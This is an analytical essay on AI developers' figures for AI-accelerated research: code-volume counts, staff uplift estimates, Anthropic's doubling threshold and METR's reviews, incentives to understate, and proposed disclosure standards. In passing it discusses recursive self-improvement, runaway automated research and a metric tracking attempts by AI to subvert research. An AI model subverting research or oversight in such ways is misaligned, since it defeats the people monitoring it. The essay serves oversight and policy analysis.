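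Most of the gap between 8 and 2 exists because the two figures are defined differently. Kwa's formula and Greenblatt's rule convert the number of lines into research speed, and neither depends on anyone having exaggerated. The second column of the next table is calculated as if new code were as useful as old code, and the third as if AI needed 1.83 times as many lines for the same work.

| | Equally useful lines | Wordier AI code |
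|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

If AI caused 80 percent of a speedup to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That is between the two results in the last row. So a company could accurately report 8 times as much code while its models improved less than twice as fast as before. METR's estimate is also far too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 from 1.8, so it can't be used to determine whether wordy code inflated the figure of 8.

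The 8 isn't inflated as a count of lines, but it is probably too high as a measure of useful code, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 3 if the corrections for wordiness and barely useful code are roughly right. Anthropic attached a warning about this to the number, so people who repeat the number without the warning are mostly to blame when it is read as a productivity gain.

The 4x figure is harder to judge because nobody outside Anthropic has measured the same people's output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as letting its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The essay called this very unlikely in April 2026.

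The code figures give a rough check for the right date. In the first quarter of 2026 engineers merged 5.8 times as much code as at the baseline, which Kwa's formula converts to an uplift of 2.4. If AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, the uplift was 2.7, and the staff's estimate of 4 was about 1.5 times as high as it should be. The speed and value answers in METR's survey suggest a similar correction. If Anthropic's staff were describing speed rather than value, and the two differ as much for them as for METR's respondents, an answer of 4 corresponds to a value uplift between 1.9 and 2.7.

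But METR's doubling is not evidence that the 4 was too high. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to a much larger uplift. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. The speed of that improvement depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the required speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.

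Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This roughly matches informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match may be a coincidence, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. The calculation also depends on AI having caused most of the doubling. If better training methods caused half of it, the labour uplift could be far smaller.

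Cotra's estimate is for October, when Anthropic had better models than in March. An uplift of 4 in March is therefore possible, but the code figures and METR's work on self-estimates both suggest it was between 2 and 3. On that evidence, the staff estimate is inflated by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The pace of progress is the only one of these quantities that both Anthropic and an outsider have measured, and the outsider's figure is higher. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that adding newer internal models raised it to METR's 1.9. The difference is well within the margin of error and does not suggest that Anthropic inflated its figure. In a companion review of the company's August risk report, METR even found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold (METR's *Review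 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

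## Do AI developers also have reasons to understate?

An AI developer that reports a higher speedup figure might have to act on it, whereas a company that reports a higher adjusted profit rarely does. Anthropic planned to have several new safeguards ready by the time its models crossed an early-warning threshold, and METR thinks they may already have crossed it. Accounting researchers have studied managers in a similar position, who gained by reporting less profit than they could have.

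### Companies that wanted to look less profitable

In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978), Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that large, profitable companies attract taxes, price controls and antitrust cases, so their managers can be expected to prefer accounting choices that lower reported profit. They tested this political-cost hypothesis on letters that companies sent to FASB about a proposal for inflation-adjusted accounts. The largest companies were more likely to support the proposal if it would reduce their reported profits. But large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides political exposure, so comparing companies by size is only a rough test of the hypothesis.

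Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tested a more specific motive for understating profits. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) investigates whether imports have injured an American industry. Low profits help to show injury, and the industry may get tariffs or quotas if the ITC finds it. The sample was 23 companies in five industries, according to 田 and 周 (2000), in *新闻纸行业在反倾销调查中的盈余管理*.

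A manager can lower profit without affecting cash by changing accruals, which are the difference between a year's profit and the cash that the business generated. Some accruals are routine, such as depreciation. Others depend on judgement, such as how much to write off for goods that may never sell. To separate the two, Jones used each company's earlier years to estimate

expected accruals = a + b × (change in revenue) + c × (property, plant and equipment)

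with every term divided by the company's total assets. The gap between actual and expected accruals is an estimate of the part that managers chose, called discretionary accruals.

Suppose a shoe manufacturer's past pattern predicts accruals of −$4 million, mostly depreciation. In the year of the investigation, its accruals are −$9 million because it wrote off a lot of unsold shoes. The difference of −$5 million is its discretionary accruals. Its profit is therefore $5 million lower than the pattern suggests, although it collected the same cash.

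Jones found that discretionary accruals lowered profit by more than expected in the year the ITC completed its investigation. Honest accounting could produce some of this result. If imports really are taking the manufacturer's customers, its unsold shoes are worth less and it should write them down. The formula adjusts for falling revenue, but not for all the other effects of a bad year.

European evidence makes the innocent explanation less likely. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that EU companies also lowered their reported profits around the start of investigations they had requested. They did so more when accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff, a pattern that is hard to explain by damage from imports. Studies of American semiconductor companies and of Canadian firms also supported Jones's findings.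 But 田 and 周 studied newsprint producers in China's first antidumping case and concluded that managers face so many constraints that their final choice is often hard to predict.

One such factor is a second audience. A listed company that asks for protection also has shareholders, who may sell if its profit falls. Smith School of Business' *Telling a tale for a tariff* reports that in the European cases, private companies, which have no share price to protect, managed their earnings downward more than listed companies did. A private company faces a similar conflict if it needs to raise money during the investigation.

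### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. The public version says that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version, which METR also read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

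The public sentence is consistent with the private estimate of 1.97, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of 1.3. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic was far from its threshold of 2 or almost at it, or that Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed the threshold. METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have told them more.

The number 2 comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. In Cotra's summary, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

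Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models, at least according to the plans that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes from the August document. These list four things the company intends to complete by the time it gets there:

- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- full logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and other problems
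- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including checks on whether the tests themselves work
- an internal team that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing all of them. If he is right, announcing that it had crossed the threshold would also reveal that it was behind on its own plan.

Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning, not evidence that the threat has arrived. The threat is automated research that compounds until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more scale. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking its models were not there yet, including their scores on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The best internal model scored 62.8 percent, and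 Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers the scores. Anthropic also acknowledged that its Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend in benchmark scores, but it believed AI had not caused that jump, which matters for the second part of the threshold.

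METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In its May review of the February report, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Both times, Anthropic's public case was more reassuring than METR thought the evidence justified.

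None of this shows why Anthropic worded the August statement as it did. A company might leave out an uncertain estimate because readers could misuse it, because competitors could learn from it, or because of the threshold, and could publish the same sentence in each case. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let METR publish its own conclusion about the threshold. Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of February's misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which did not flatter the company.

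Its later statements about the same quantity were less reassuring:

| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2 times, possibly above |
| September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Documentation for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
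| November | Filing for a share sale | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

The September and Haiku figures come from Mowshowitz, and the last statement comes from Cotra. The statements need not conflict, because a minimum of 1.5 is compatible with an estimate just below 2, and Anthropic's models improved between July and November. The most direct public warning about the threshold appeared in a filing for prospective shareholders. They can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing, so its lawyers have a reason to mention anything that might happen soon.

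Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads its second part. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, which is METR's best guess for AI's share, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That is below the threshold if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but Anthropic has crossed it, as Cotra concludes, if AI only has to be the main cause. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its February report, and Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

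Mowshowitz also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. That would weaken the incentive to understate, because a developer that can get around the threshold doesn't need to report a lower figure.

### Can both of Google's statements be true?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported much less acceleration than Anthropic. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Argon model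 scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

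The October finding compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about causes, so both can be true. Suppose a laboratory's index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped with research. The easy ideas have since run out, so the index would now rise by only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it still rises by 10. The laboratory can truthfully report no acceleration and also credit AI with 40 percent of its progress, which is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

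Anthropic's August statement is similarly ambiguous. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, but the threshold compares the present with an earlier period. If progress is getting harder, the first comparison gives a higher number than the second.

The explanations for Argon's above-trend score are harder to reconcile. Google's safety report credits computing power and organisational investment, while Kavukcuoglu, its laboratory's chief, partly credits AI for recent gains that may include Argon's. All of these could have contributed, but neither statement gives their shares. Kavukcuoglu may instead have been thinking of newer models, or of how often Google releases models, which can increase without the models improving any faster.

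### Do the pressures cancel out?

The same reader can give a developer reasons to prefer either a higher or a lower figure:

| Reader | Reason for a higher figure | Reason for a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Suggests a lasting lead | Legal trouble if the claim proves false |
| Customers | Advertises the coding tools | Little |
| Recruits | Suggests one person can achieve a lot | May put off people worried about safety |
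| Governments | Supports a call to slow the whole industry | Invites regulation of the company |
| Safety reviewers | Little | Brings the company's own thresholds closer |
| Rivals | May discourage them from competing | Shows them that automated research pays |

Anthropic's case clearly illustrates the political consequences of a high speedup figure. On the day METR published its assessment, AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Four days later, Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A reported speedup of 1.3 would probably have attracted less attention.

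But the political-cost hypothesis fits AI developers less well than manufacturers. The large companies Watts and Zimmerman studied wanted the government to leave them alone, while the companies Jones studied wanted its help, and reporting low profits served both aims. An AI developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report little acceleration, but one that wants a coordinated slowdown has a reason to report a lot. Anthropic's chief executive had called for such a slowdown, and in September Anthropic reported that Claude leads a rapidly growing share of research. Under the usual political-cost argument, we would expect it to publish a less alarming figure.

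Competition mainly gives a developer a reason to withhold figures rather than lower them, and more reason to withhold details than totals. Consistent with this, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment but left in the overall estimate of the pace.

Pressures to overstate and understate could cancel out if everyone read the same number. They seem to have partly done so in the European trade cases, because a listed company can't easily show officials a low profit and shareholders a high one. AI developers, however, have several figures to choose from. Google announced its 75 percent code share at a customer conference and said in a safety report that it had found no significant acceleration. Anthropic published its count of 8 times as much code in a June essay for the public and wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in its August risk report. All four statements can be accurate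 because they describe different things.

But the choice of audience doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic put its warning about the 8 in the same June essay. A better test would compare what a developer tells different audiences about the same quantity at the same time. The two versions of the August risk report come closest, and they differ in how much they reveal but not in the estimate. There is good evidence that developers emphasise different figures for different readers, but little evidence that they give different readers contradictory values for the same quantity.

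Understatement is most likely where a figure has direct consequences, as when accounting data affected the tariff. No known threshold depends on how much code AI writes, so developers have little reason to understate that share. But one does depend on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and Anthropic both measures the pace and decides whether it has. Managers sometimes use exclusions to lift earnings just above a forecast, whereas a developer facing a safety threshold would find a result just below it more convenient.

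Researchers can look for this kind of behaviour in earnings without knowing anyone's motives. *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually many companies with small profits and unusually few with small losses. If developers kept reporting speedups just below their thresholds and almost never just above them, that would be similar evidence of understatement. So far there is one such figure, Anthropic's, and the public learned how close it was to 2 only because METR had read the private version.

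## What rules cover AI speedup figures, and are common definitions forming?

A developer can choose what its speedup figure counts, what it compares the figure with, and whether to publish it. No US law seems to require or define such a figure. The laws that do apply mainly punish false statements, so they have little effect on figures that are accurate under the developer's own definition.

### When would a speedup figure be fraud?

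US securities law forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead investors by leaving out a fact they need. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The law covers both private and listed companies, and it applies to blog posts as well as annual reports.

The SEC has already acted against exaggerated claims about automation. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had falsely claimed that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking. The vast majority of orders needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping-app company Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing it by hand. Prosecutors in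 a parallel criminal case put the app's true automation rate at effectively zero.

Both claims resemble a code share, because they were about how much of the work AI did, but they were false under any reasonable definition. Anthropic's engineers did merge about 8 times as many lines of code, so anyone alleging fraud would have to show that the number was a half-truth. Anthropic's warning that the figure overstates the productivity gain makes that hard. An executive who repeated the number to investors without the warning would be taking a greater risk.

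Staff estimates are opinions, which the law treats more leniently than statements of fact. But in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer that announces an uplift of 4 should therefore explain that the number comes from employees' own estimates, as Anthropic did.

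Speedup figures are probably more material for Anthropic than for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors in a company with that plan would want to know how much progress it has made.

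### Does Anthropic's share filing include a figure?

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Three days later, it published the essay with the 8-times figure. The public version of the registration statement, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26.

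The filing does seem to give a share of code written by AI. LeMagIT's French report on it is titled *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". In June Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code, or at least 90 percent with scripts and experiments included. The new 90 percent could reflect five more months of progress or a return to the broader definition. It could also cover only the code for Claude itself, not everything Anthropic's engineers write. A reader would need the definition to know whether the share had changed.

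The SEC's expectations for defining a figure depend partly on where it appears. The agency's KPI guidance covers management's discussion of the company's finances, which a registration statement must contain, so a code share given there should come with a definition and an explanation of how it was calculated. If the figure appears only in the description of the business, the guidance doesn't strictly apply, but the law against false statements still does. Investors who buy shares in the offering also have a stronger claim than usual, because they can sue the company over a material error in the registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them.

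The SEC doesn't vouch for any of these numbers. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But SEC staff can ask a company to define a metric before its shares go on sale, and they later publish the correspondence. That correspondence could contain the first precise public definition of a code share.

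### Do the state laws require one?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on the most capable AI models. They deal with severe risks, and none seems to require a speedup figure. OpenAI supports all three, but in September 2026 it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to continue publishing "even without such a requirement".

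SB 53 may still affect what developers can say about their speedup. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Suppose a developer privately estimated that AI had made its research 2.5 times faster, but wrote in a public risk report that the effect was negligible. California's attorney general might object, even though investors would have little reason to complain about such a modest claim. Anthropic's statement that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with its private estimate, so it is not an example of this.

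The same law requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can keep the summaries confidential. A speedup figure would fit in such a summary, although the law doesn't require one.

### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tracking

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a plan for a federal law, goes much further. Developers would have to publish reports tracking their progress towards recursive self-improvement, with trade secrets redacted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would develop the measurements. Developers would share their results with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the results periodically.

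This plan has everything that made newspaper circulation a standard measure, including a common method, a duty to report and an outside check. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), repeated in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should develop common measures, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

There is no common method yet. In a critique of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the plan's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, such as metrics for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI made a similar point in the plan, writing that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this progress. If Congress required tracking before anyone had agreed on a measure, a developer could comply by publishing whichever figure it liked, such as agent-workdays.

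OpenAI would also gain from the law. The plan would override state laws on the same risks, leaving the company with one set of rules, and competitors would have to publish figures that OpenAI already publishes voluntarily. Property companies also benefited from Nareit's definition of funds from operations (FFO), so self-interest doesn't make a common standard less likely. But because developers could gain from the choice of measure, it is important that CAISI makes it rather than one of them.

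OpenAI also wants developers to agree on voluntary standards without waiting for Congress. But Lehane said the most urgent subject was monitoring models for misbehaviour, so common speedup figures may come later.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

The most detailed proposal for common measures is still the one that Chan and colleagues published in March 2026. Their 14 metrics fall into four groups:

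| Source of the data | Number of metrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 5 | Trials with and without AI; computing power needed for a fixed test score |
| Surveys | 2 | Staff estimates of productivity; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational records | 3 | How researchers spend their time; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | 4 | Number of researchers; capital share of research spending |

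Capital share, the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to computing power, is the metric closest to an ordinary financial figure. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, because a developer would spend more on computing and less on staff. An auditor could check much of it, because both kinds of spending are in the accounts.

Capital share can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends 3 billion dollars on computing power and 1 billion on research staff, a capital share of 75 percent. The next year it spends 7 billion on computing to train a much larger model, and still 1 billion on staff. The share rises to 87.5 percent, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Capital share is therefore a weak measure of automation, although it is easy to audit. The code share is a better measure but harder to audit.

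Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics in combination. They also think companies could start on several of them soon, including capital share, the number of researchers and staff surveys. But they leave many details open, such as which survey questions to ask. METR gave a little guidance on this in its review of Anthropic's February survey, where it recommended more neutral framing, a larger sample and more finely graded answers. If Anthropic and OpenAI asked the same questions on the same date, readers could at least compare the answers.

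### Two companies use Epoch's task list differently

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a common list of research tasks. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. Epoch found O\*NET's tasks too vague for AI research. One is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

Epoch therefore listed more than 60 tasks in six categories, which cover deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. It then rated how far current AI automates each task:

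| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task while a human does most of the work |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task while a human supervises |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

Within three months OpenAI and Anthropic had both used this work, but they used different parts of it, so this may not be the start of a standard. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch's categories of work, which showed that agents had spread from writing code to tasks such as monitoring experiments. Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale to estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of research and development, but applied the scale to its own 542 categories of work.

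OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can't be compared. If an agent makes ten failed attempts at a script before an engineer takes over, those attempts add a lot of text to OpenAI's count for building code, but the same task might rate only a 2 on Anthropic's scale.

Companies that used the same scale could still get different results by dividing the work differently. Suppose a developer lists ten tasks and AI leads three of them, or 30 percent. If the developer splits one of those three into four smaller tasks and AI leads all four, AI leads 6 of 13 tasks, or 46 percent. Epoch says it split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule is sensible, but developers may disagree about when it applies. Weighting tasks by the time people used to spend on them would remove the effect of splitting.

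The ratings are another source of disagreement, and Epoch calls its own ratings quite subjective. Before comparing two companies' results, an outsider could ask both companies to rate the same hundred task descriptions and check whether the ratings agree.

Epoch presents its list as a first attempt and asks researchers to correct it. Nareit's first definition of funds from operations (FFO) was also loose, but Nareit was the property companies' trade body, and the SEC later backed its definition. Epoch has no comparable authority over AI developers.

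### What could replace the audited number?

Regulation G works because the company's own figure and the GAAP figure it is reconciled to are both in dollars, and an auditor has checked the GAAP figure. For speedup figures, no audited measure of research speed exists, and developers haven't agreed on a unit for one. The best candidates to stand in for the audited figure are results on fixed tests, controlled trials and records of researchers' time, all of which are among Chan and colleagues' metrics.

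Chan and colleagues would measure how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same score on a fixed test. Suppose a score took 100 units of computing power in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 12.5 in 2026. Efficiency doubled in the first year and quadrupled in the second. Quadrupling is two doublings, so progress was twice as fast in the second year. A developer could truthfully advertise either "4 times as efficient" or "twice the pace", so even this measure would need a rule on wording.

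Outsiders can run many fixed tests, but the tests' main weakness is that they don't show what caused an acceleration in AI progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, before AI agents were doing much research. Tests also stop being informative when models reach the maximum score or have seen the questions in training.

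Controlled trials measure the effect of AI directly. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The results from people working alone provide the baseline that staff otherwise have to imagine when they estimate their own uplift from AI.

But METR had trouble running its second trial because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and researchers at an AI company may be even less willing. Chan and colleagues add that people's skills vary, which makes trials hard to compare over time. If a company measured an uplift of 2 among senior researchers in March and 3 among new recruits in September, it couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better AI. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because AI helps more with well-defined work than with vague problems. A company that chose both the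 participants and the tasks would have almost as much freedom over its figure as it has now.

Software could automatically log how researchers divide their day between writing code, planning, reviewing and other work. These logs would improve on current guesses, such as the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa's estimate of uplift depends on.

The records needed are from before AI changed the work, so a company that didn't keep them can't create them now. Current records are also hard to interpret. A researcher might spend an hour reading a paper while four agents write code, and the software would have to classify that hour as reading, coding or supervision. Chan and colleagues also mention privacy, since few people want an employer to log their whole day.

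Fixed tests are the most practical of these, because METR has already used them to estimate Anthropic's pace of progress from the company's own scores. But they can't be the starting point of a reconciliation, because no list of additions and subtractions can turn a pace of 2 into 8 times as many lines of code.

The SEC's rule on giving the GAAP figure equal prominence would be easier to copy than its reconciliation requirement. A developer that reported producing 8 times as much code could put its best estimate of the pace of progress next to that figure, in the same size type. Readers would see that the two numbers measure different things, even if they couldn't calculate one from the other.

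### A model disclosure for "8 times as much code"

A developer could also explain the figure itself much better, at little cost. A minimal disclosure would have six parts, which follow the SEC's guidance on KPIs with two additions for AI (the baseline and the attribution method). For Anthropic's output figure, much of the information is already public:

| Part | What Anthropic has published | What it could add |
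|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lines of code merged per engineer | Whether this is the mean or the median |
| Baseline | 2024 in one place, 2021–2025 in another | One period, with the number of lines |
| Attribution method | Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged lines, and the records miss some | Who gets credit when an engineer edits Claude's draft |
| Exclusions | Some merged lines are machine-generated | How many, now and in the baseline period |
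| Changes since last time | None announced | Whether the figure will continue, and if not, why |
| Past values | Growth by quarter | The same quarters recalculated after any change |

The baseline is the most urgent thing to correct. Anthropic gave two baselines in the same essay, and the coverage used three. Fortune (2026) compared the current figure with the period before 2025, Tom's Hardware with 2021 to 2025, and the marketing site SmarterX with 2024. The choice matters because output had already begun to rise in 2025.

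The attribution method matters less here than for the code share, because a count of merged lines is the same whoever wrote them. It becomes important if the developer says AI caused the increase, because output per engineer can also rise when a company hires better engineers, reorganises its code or starts merging work that used to stay on people's own computers.

With the exclusions, the developer could publish something close to a reconciliation. The software that stores a company's code records every merge, so the total number of merged lines is a reasonable place to start. An invented developer might report, per engineer per day:

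| Line | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 100 | 800 | 8 times |
| Machine-generated lines | −10 | −160 | |
| Lines written by people or AI | 90 | 640 | 7.1 times |
| Lines deleted or replaced within 30 days | −10 | −240 | |
| Lines still in use after 30 days | 80 | 400 | 5 times |

Readers who care only about code that lasts can use the bottom row, and those who think machine-generated code is useful can put those lines back, just as an investor can put the expense of stock pay back into adjusted earnings. The bottom row still doesn't measure research speed, because wordy or pointless code can stay in use for years.

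Companies that report adjusted earnings usually use exclusions to improve a disappointing number, but each exclusion from an AI speedup figure lowers an impressive one. A developer that wants to look fast therefore has no reason to publish the lower figures unless a rule or a sceptical customer demands them.

Someone would also have to check the table. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but those audits only establish that management processes exist. A voluntary standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, covers their independence and access to AI systems and data, but does not require access to the underlying code or the development process. Neither standard would lead anyone to recount the merged lines, but both companies have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to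 an employee's, which should be enough for a recount.

### Would disclosure reveal trade secrets?

Most of the model disclosure would reveal little to competitors. Once a company has announced that its engineers merge 8 times as much code, for example, telling rivals whether that figure is a mean or a median gives away little more. Developers can still reasonably object that competitors also read these figures. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason, and OpenAI's plan would allow redactions too.

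The case for confidentiality is stronger for figures such as capital share or the division of computing power, which could reveal a company's strategy. For these, Chan and colleagues suggest governments collect the numbers confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals or averages. With so few developers, averages offer less protection. Suppose three developers report capital shares of 60, 70 and 80 percent and the government publishes the average of 70. The developer at 60 can work out that its two competitors average 75. If only two developers reported, each could calculate the other's share exactly.

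A company could instead show the detailed records to an outside assessor and publish only the definition, the total and the assessor's conclusion. This would work only if the assessor could announce that a company had withheld something important, as METR was able to do.

### Would the figures distort the work?

A measure often becomes less accurate once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Engineers paid by the line of code would ask their agents for longer code, so a disclosure could state whether anyone's pay depends on the figure. Liu and Tsang's study of property companies supports such disclosure, because the link between executives' bonuses and inflated FFO disappeared where companies disclosed how the bonuses depended on FFO.

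Publishing measures in pairs would also help, because gaming both takes more effort, though developers could still do it. The number of merged lines could be paired with the share that survives 30 days, because wordy code raises the first but much of it may not last. Agent-workdays could be paired with the share of tasks agents complete without help, because leaving agents running overnight raises only the first.

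The problem is more serious when a figure has legal consequences. Bodkin and colleagues criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for not saying what level of their published metrics would trigger limits on development. They also cite a survey in which one researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of runaway AI progress. When figures have no consequences, developers have less reason to distort them, but regulators can't do much with them.

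Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting AI research by whether people can explain it, rather than by its speed. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A regulator could use these audits to check whether people still understand the research, which matters for safety at any speed, but nobody has yet tried them at a leading developer. The audits also wouldn't measure how fast the research is going, so a regulator that cares about the pace would still need a speedup figure. It may be safest to use that figure to decide when to investigate, because a developer would then gain less from reporting 1.9 instead of 2 than it would if reaching 2 automatically halted its work.
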